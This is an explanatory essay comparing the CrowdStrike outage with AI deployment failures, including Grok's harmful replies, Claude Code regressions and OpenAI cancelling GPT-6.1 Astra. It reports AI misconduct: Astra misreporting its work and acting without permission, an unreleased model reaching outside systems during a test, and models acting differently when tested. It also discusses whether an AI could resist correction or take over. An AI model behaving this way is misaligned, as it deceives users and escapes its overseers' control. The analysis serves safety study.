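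xAI's staff found the harmful lines by removing instructions and watching how the replies changed, a method called ablation. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to match the tone of the post it was answering, and a third was to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. These instructions led Grok to join in when a thread already contained hate speech.

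xAI normally tests a new model by itself, then connects it to the X bot and tests the two together, including the system prompt, with posts typical of different kinds of X users. The company did not say whether the code update of 7 July went through these tests. If it did not, the tests had no chance of finding the fault. If it did, they may have used the prompt as xAI had written it instead of the longer text that the new code assembled. A test of exactly what the model received in service would have avoided the second problem.

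Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot on X at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. The update was live for about 16 hours. A company can often reverse its latest changes before it knows which one caused the problem, and xAI did not explain why it did not do so. Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that people could still talk to Grok privately while the public bot was off. xAI said that no other service using its models was affected. If this is right, it is good evidence that the fault lay in the bot's code and prompt, but outsiders could not easily check xAI's claim.

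There is reason to doubt that xAI's explanation was complete. Gruber (2025), a technology writer, quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who had noticed that the line about political correctness did not appear in xAI's published history of its prompts. After an earlier incident, xAI had made publishing its prompts its main promise of openness, and Gruber concluded that the company did not publish all of them. The omission does not contradict xAI's account, because the published history went back only to May 2025 and the old instructions could have been older. But it means that nobody outside xAI could use the published prompts to find out what instructions Grok was given.

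Engadget also reported that Grok sometimes referred to the Nazis without any prompting. If so, matching the tone of extremist posts cannot explain every reply, although the other instructions might. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had announced a "significant" improvement to Grok a few days earlier, so something else may also have changed.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse. It attributed the incident to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model, and pointed out that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. This reasonably explains why someone wrote the old instructions. It explains less about how they came back into use, and xAI's account of that could still be correct.

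A week later, xAI had to change the prompts of its newest model, Grok 4. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found a popular joke about the July incident and gave undesirable answers based on it. Willison (2025) quoted xAI's description of this problem and of a second one, in which the model, when asked for its opinion, sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said to match its answer to theirs. The deleted instructions do not explain this behaviour, which came from the model's own reasoning and web searches.

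In the earlier incident, in May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), someone had changed the prompt without permission and bypassed the usual code review. xAI promised to stop employees from changing prompts without review. The July text was added through a code update, so a rule about editing prompts might not have covered it.

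After July, xAI deleted the old instructions, rewrote the system and tested it on simulations of the posts that had caused trouble. It also said it had added monitoring and new steps before release, but did not describe them.

### Claude Code: three faults with similar symptoms

Claude Code is a program in which Anthropic's Claude models write and edit software. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. Customers who used the models directly through the API did not have these problems.

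| Change | In service in 2026 | Results of Anthropic's checks | What the checks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse work with much less waiting | Many users preferred to wait |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | No fault found in reviews or tests | The program kept deleting it on every later turn |
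| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | No decline in the evaluations used | A 3% drop on another evaluation |

The lower default was more a mistake of judgement than of testing. At the high setting, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests correctly showed that the medium setting would be faster and slightly less capable, and the program displayed a message explaining the change. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see and change, but most users left it on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic made high the default again.

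The deletion fault was a real bug. Claude normally keeps a record of its earlier reasoning in a session so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cached copy would be gone and the servers would have to process the conversation again, so engineers decided to shorten the conversation at that point by deleting old reasoning once.

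The bug made the program delete all but the latest block of reasoning for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. It repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

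The change had passed several reviews by people and software, different kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide the bug. One affected how messages queued on the servers and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested a version built for customers. The bug also occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour, which is common when people take a break for lunch but rare in automated tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

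Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew that the code contained a serious bug. It did not report how many false alarms the same reviewer would raise on good code, which matters because engineers soon ignore a reviewer that raises too many.

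Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added two sentences to the prompt that limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released this limit with the model after weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit.

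A drop this small is difficult to detect. Suppose Claude Code solves 70% of the tasks in an evaluation under the old prompt and 67% under the new one. If each prompt were tested on a separate set of tasks, each set would need about 1,900 tasks for the difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. With 500 tasks in each set, the difference would be only about one standard error. Running the same tasks under both prompts would make the drop easier to detect, but a small evaluation could still miss it.

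Anthropic found the drop on only one evaluation from the wider set, and anyone who runs enough evaluations will find a few drops by chance. But the drop was similar in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cited a Reddit user's report as further support for the diagnosis. The user said that instructions to be brief had remained in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal, and that a script to counteract them had improved the results. But this was one person's experience, without a controlled comparison.

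These problems took much longer to detect than those with GPT-4o or Grok. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback or reproduce the problems. The lower default and the deletion bug were both live from 26 March to 7 April, so users who tried the program at different times and in different ways described different faults. Restoring the default on 7 April would not have helped someone whose main problem was the bug.

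InfoQ also quoted a user who pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with Claude directly, but an automated series of tasks can hide it until several steps later. Better monitoring might have helped. Stella Laurenzo, a user, independently analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic did not confirm every claim in her report, but tracking this kind of behaviour could reveal a decline before complaints accumulate.

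Anthropic's changes to its release rules were more specific than xAI's. It will run a wide set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will continue to test the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact version customers use. Any change that might make Claude less capable will have a waiting period and a gradual release, but someone still has to recognise that the change carries that risk. The length limit would clearly qualify, but engineers thought of the deletion of old reasoning as an efficiency improvement, much as CrowdStrike thought of its content as configuration data.

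### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopped before release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled the release in September because of the model's test results. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when this might be unsafe.

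*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI had evaluations for both problems and that the model did worse on them than its predecessor. This is the main difference from GPT-4o, which had no release test for sycophancy. The comparison with the predecessor was also important because a model may pass a fixed standard and still be worse than the one it replaces.

A small trial with users might not have caught these faults. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up on a task, which users would probably like. Users who are told a job is finished may also rate the answer highly without checking the work. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding laziness at obstacles, so an improvement in one could easily have caused the decline in the other.

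Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection is fair, since a company with less money or a closer competitor could see the same results and release the model anyway. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release voluntarily, and rules of the kind it adopted after GPT-4o appear to have worked. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November.

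### What do the current release rules cover?

The most formal rules apply to new models with dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says the company will not release a model with a "High" level of such abilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models with reward signals.

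xAI (2026), in a framework dated 30 June, promises a full assessment of severe risks at least once a year and says it may run smaller evaluations at certain trigger points. A yearly assessment could not have caught the July 2025 fault, which lasted 16 hours. Frameworks like these deal with what a model is able to do, while the faults in Grok and Claude Code came from prompts, settings and code around models that the companies had already released.

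OpenAI's rule about behaviour and Anthropic's rule about prompts come closer to covering the everyday changes that caused trouble. But neither company, in its account of its incident, gives the size of the first group in a gradual release or the wait before the next group. The staging rule depends on these figures, and without them outsiders cannot tell how many users a similar fault would reach.

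Settings outside the model can also go wrong. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it undercounted most users' usage during the first week. *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (The News International, 2026) reports that after the correction, people reached their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol, a cheaper model, than they had the week before. OpenAI did not charge anyone for the difference. The error did little harm, but it affected most users for days, and people getting extra usage have little reason to complain.

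## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

The CrowdStrike outage suggests a general argument about how software that runs in many copies can fail everywhere at once:

1. Many copies depend on one component.
2. That component has a latent defect.
3. The checks miss the defect because they share a blind spot.
4. Many copies meet the trigger at about the same time.
5. The harm grows faster than anyone can correct it.

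All five premises were true of Falcon on 19 July 2024. AI models certainly share components and contain defects, and the checks on them often have blind spots. Whether copies of a model would fail together, and whether anyone could correct the fault in time, depends much more on how people use the model.

### Shared components and hidden defects

Copies of the same version of a hosted model have the same weights. They are more alike than Falcon's installations were, because CrowdStrike's customers ran several sensor versions on machines with different software. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people may adapt them differently, but the adapted models all start from the same weights and may keep their faults.

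The defect in Falcon was a wrong number and a missing check, and engineers could locate both. An AI model's behaviour comes from a huge number of weights, and a defect is usually a tendency to respond badly to some kind of request. Nobody can list every possible request, so it is safe to assume that some of these tendencies remain undiscovered. But most of them probably do little harm, like most undiscovered bugs in ordinary software, and the comparison with the outage depends on a serious one.

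### Blind spots in the checks

CrowdStrike could have found its fault by comparing the 21 input fields its template defined with the 20 inputs its sensor code supplied. A company can't check a model's behaviour with a count like this. It can write down that its model should not flatter people, but it cannot compare that sentence with the model's weights. It has to test the model on examples and judge the answers, and people choose the examples according to what they think might go wrong.

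Staff at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before the GPT-4o update, and the company was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had not turned any of this work into a release test, but it is easier to add a test for a known danger than for an unforeseen one.

Researchers often use one language model to grade another, which can recreate the weakness in CrowdStrike's Content Validator. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge and marked other models' answers against the judge's, so a wrong answer counted as right when the judge had made the same mistake. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more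 accurate ones. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge against known answers.

Some models also behave differently when they suspect a test, so good results may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Would the copies fail together?

Nearly every Windows machine uses named pipes, so the new channel file soon crashed the machines that received it. People ask an AI model for very different things, though, so a fault in its weights will usually appear only in scattered conversations. If a model handles 100 million conversations a day and a fault spoils one in 100,000, about 1,000 conversations go wrong each day, and most organisations that use the model notice nothing.

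This variety also makes the fault harder to find. Testing CrowdStrike's update on a single machine would have revealed its fault, but a trial of 10,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a bad answer, and a reviewer who saw one might take it for an ordinary mistake.

Faults in a system prompt or the surrounding code are closer to CrowdStrike's because they can affect conversations on any subject, as the old instructions in Grok's prompt did. People's requests are also not fully independent, since a big news story can lead millions of people to ask about the same thing on the same day. Within hours, a harmful instruction hidden on a popular web page could reach many agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software.

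### Can anyone correct the fault in time?

A hosted model is much easier to restore than a crashed PC. OpenAI returned ChatGPT to the earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours, and nobody had to visit a machine. A provider can also give a new model to a small share of users first and send their requests back to the old one if something goes wrong.

But nobody can correct a fault until somebody notices it. A blue screen is obvious, so CrowdStrike reversed its file within 78 minutes, though repairing the affected computers took much longer. With GPT-4o, recognising the problem was the slow part. The faults in Claude Code lasted for weeks, partly because the program still worked, but less well. A model that started to give slightly worse medical advice might do so for months without a monitoring system recording an error.

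Rolling back a model also does not undo its actions. This matters little for an answer that nobody has acted on, but an agent may send messages, move money or delete files. If 10,000 agents each take 100 actions an hour, they take 24 million actions during a 24-hour rollback. If one action in 10,000 is wrong and irreversible, 2,400 mistakes remain after the rollback. Cloudflare had a similar problem with ordinary software in February 2026, when engineers stopped a faulty program within an hour but needed several more hours to rebuild the settings it had deleted.

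### Faulty updates and flaws that every copy already has

The trigger on 19 July was an update that CrowdStrike sent out, so the company could have sent it to a few machines first. No company can do this with an event in the outside world. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, discussed both kinds of trigger the day after the outage in *Cyber-Hurricanes and Automotive Software* (2024). Some of his examples are faulty updates. In others, every vehicle already has the flaw and an event exposes it. For example, a power cut could darken a city's traffic lights and leave a whole fleet of robotaxis unable to handle junctions. People who had given up their own cars might need robotaxis to escape a wildfire, and find that the software did not allow driving on a road surrounded by flames.

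Koopman calls these events cyber-hurricanes because a hurricane damages a whole town at once. Insurers share the risk of real hurricanes among themselves through reinsurance, but a car company cannot share damage to its reputation this way.

By the staging rule, a gradual release can limit the damage from such a flaw only if the event happens during the rollout. Suppose a company releases a model in stages over 75 hours and keeps it in service for 26 weeks, and the event is equally likely at any moment. The chance that it happens during the rollout is 75 in 4,368, or about 1.7%. If it happens later, every copy already has the flaw, and staging gives no protection. A rollout ten times as long would raise the chance to only about 17%, and the last users would wait a month for the new model.

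A new type of fraud, a change in the law or a joke that spreads online might trigger a flaw in an AI model. Grok 4, for example, found such a joke when people asked for its surname. Returning to the previous version may not help, because that version may have the same flaw. A company can reduce this risk by testing the model in unusual situations before release and limiting what it can do without a person's approval. Customers can prepare to work without the model for a while.

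### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An organisation can also use several models, so that a flaw in one does not affect everything. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On the first leaderboard the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On the second it was 42%, compared with about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

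Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would probably mislead people too. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the agreement, since good models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a different task, in which 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. The models tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. An audit found possible errors in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

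The overlap seems to be even greater in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasts have errors of equal size and the correlation between each pair is *ρ*, averaging them leaves this fraction of the error variance:

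(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

Averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 leaves 85% of the error variance of a single forecast, so the second and third models add little. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging would leave 47%. The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from earlier research. An event nobody could have foreseen also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so not all of the correlation is due to the models.

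Choosing models from different developers makes their errors somewhat less correlated. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 for repeated runs of the same model, 0.52 for different models in one family and 0.47 for models from different families.

A majority vote among models does not always correct their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models outvoting the best one may account for some of that gap. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select that answer.

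If every model is wrong, no vote can produce the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. With so few failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction. An organisation that checks only the correlations between pairs may therefore overestimate the protection it gets from using many models.

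These results are a good reason not to rely on one model to catch another's mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about outages. A model that fails a hard exam question today would probably also have failed it when it was released. Even if their models make the same mistakes, two companies are unlikely to send out the same faulty update at the same time.

### Can a shared model do harm when nothing breaks?

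Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can lead to worse decisions even when the algorithm works normally and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have given it an independent opinion.

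Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Both follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the further it is from the true order. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| The firm uses | If the other firm uses its own evaluator | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
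|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get 1.236, less than the 1.241 they would have got if both had kept their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm with this effect exists for any level of human accuracy.

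The loss in this example is less than half of one percent, and later work suggests that such losses are limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that it does not seem to be a grave risk. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can be the best option if it combines many independent estimates. In simulations, such a system did slightly better than separate algorithms, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. But language models' estimates are not very independent, and one faulty update to a combined system could still affect everyone who uses it.

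Monoculture can also harm individuals. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. This measures agreement, not error, since perfectly accurate firms would all reject the same 75%. But if several models misjudge an applicant in the same way, that person has few other places to apply.

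### Could an AI failure allow no second attempt?

CrowdStrike's customers could repair their machines and carry on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a failure of superhuman AI could leave nobody able to try again.

*Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) uses space probes to illustrate mistakes that cannot be corrected. In November 1982, NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars an update to manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA lost contact permanently. CrowdStrike's update also disabled the channel engineers needed to send a fix, but people could still reach the machines in person.

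One reader objected that more care before sending the Viking update could have prevented the mistake. That is fair, and Yudkowsky's other example, the Mars Observer, is better evidence that some failures are hard to foresee. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers understood the chemistry and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced those exact conditions.

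The argument about AI begins with weak systems, whose failures researchers can learn from because people can still switch the systems off and fix them. At some point, a system may become capable of preventing this. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes that as the point after which "failure kills the observer". The methods that worked on weaker systems then have to work on the stronger one, which differs from everything researchers have tested, at the first attempt, because there may not be a second.

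Other alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, have replied that experiments on earlier systems will teach people a great deal. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he does not deny this but doubts they will teach people enough. Much of the disagreement is about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. It also depends on whether a badly aligned system would try to seize power, since people could probably still correct one that merely performed its tasks badly.

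In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith looks for ways to avoid such a dangerous first attempt. He recommends keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI system could take over, even if it tried. He thinks some other situations would be harder to avoid if superhuman agents worked throughout the economy.

Another reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that passing one dangerous test may also not be enough. If every new model had an independent 1% chance of causing an irrecoverable failure, the chance of avoiding such a failure would fall to about half after 69 models. In an endless series of models, the chance of never having one stays above zero only if the risks shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

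In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual adoption to expose most problems early enough to fix them. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem and would put the main defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity.

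In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions and causes a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle the question. They recommend a policy of resilience, which *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes as adapting quickly to effects that nobody can predict. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees that advanced AI would spread slowly, and argues that a risk should not get low priority for being speculative.

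The CrowdStrike outage partly supports the case for resilience. Hospitals and airlines suffered badly, but most used backup procedures, repaired their machines and returned to normal within days. The outage also shows a weakness in relying on gradual adoption. The four earlier Template Instances had all worked, but none had used field 21. A model's success at unimportant tasks is good evidence only if those tasks require the behaviour that will matter later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents to do most of their damage in the country that regulates adoption badly. That may be true of many AI products, but one American company's mistake disrupted services around the world in little more than an hour.

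For Yudkowsky and Soares, the outage is a good example of a capable company overlooking a familiar kind of fault and losing its normal way of making repairs. It is not evidence that an AI system would resist correction, because the faulty file had no goals and did nothing to stop an administrator from deleting it.

A Lawfare review of the book identifies three questions the book leaves unsettled: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The outage is relevant only to the third, as an example of how companies respond to warnings. CrowdStrike began releasing content in stages within weeks of its own failure, but the earlier failures at Symantec and McAfee had not persuaded it to do so. This suggests that a small AI accident at one company may not lead others to change.

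A long record of recoveries also cannot rule out an irrecoverable disaster, because nobody would be left to record it, though this does not make such a disaster likely. AI systems themselves would provide better evidence, particularly whether they try to avoid correction and how easily people can stop them.

### Which remedies would help?

The usual remedies protect much better against a faulty update than against a flaw that every copy already has.

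| Remedy | Against a faulty update | Against a flaw already in every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Limits the damage if early users reveal the fault in time | Helps only if the trigger happens during the rollout |
| Models from several developers | Provides a working alternative | Helps only where their flaws differ |
| Tested rollback | Restores the service but does not undo actions | Fails if the older version has the same flaw |
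| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Does not limit how many users receive the fault | Gives people time to find the flaw before it affects a successor |

Staged releases make even more sense for AI models than for security content. A delay of several days can leave customers without protection from a new attack, but few people urgently need a slightly better chatbot. A company can therefore watch the first group of users for a week before releasing a model more widely, which would have been long enough for the trouble with GPT-4o to become obvious. It still has to measure changes in behaviour as well as crashes and complaints, and compare the first group with users of the old model. Changes to prompts, default settings and the surrounding code also need staged releases, with exceptions for urgent safety fixes.

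Version diversity has moderate benefits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote several versions of the same program. A majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also warns that different brand names are weak evidence of independence, because developers train on overlapping data and use the same tests. A vote also cannot correct a mistaken specification that people gave to every model.

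A second developer's model is probably more useful as a backup. An organisation could switch to it after a bad update if it had tested the switch beforehand. But using more systems is not always safer. If five AI systems each had an independent 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, the total risk would be almost 5%.

**Tested rollback** requires a company to keep the previous model ready and check that it still works with current data and tools. Staff also need a way to restore it without relying on the failed AI system. For agents, the rollback plan must also cover their actions. For example, a payment could wait an hour before becoming final, and a deleted file could stay in a backup for a month. These measures don't help with published weights, which the developer cannot recall.

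**A wait between generations** is a newer proposal. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November, he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that develops a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to keep control of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds a better successor without human involvement.

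This wait works a little like bake time, but it separates one model from the next rather than one group of users from another. It gives staff a chance to find a serious flaw before the model can pass it on or help conceal it. But the wait is useful only if people run tests that could reveal the flaw, and some flaws take longer than the wait to appear. CrowdStrike's named-pipe code was available to all customers for 142 days before the trigger came. Amodei also proposes mandatory risk assessments and outside evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators could make better use of the time because they may not share the developers' assumptions.

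Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times (2026) linked the difference to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety with investors' demands, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Häggström (2026) called the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He imagined that the most dangerous period might involve six more generations of Claude models. Six waits of 14 days add up to only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540.

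In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect. If the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, so they are better for comparing the two waits than for predicting dates.

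Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Under Lifland's model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. But the postponement has other benefits. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of serious issues fixed would be a better measure of what the time achieved.

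Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes good choices can make the risks very small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. A 90-day wait is far too short if Lifland is right, but it may be enough if Amodei is right and competitors also wait. If only one company waits, it alone bears the losses from the delay, and a less careful rival may build the next model first.
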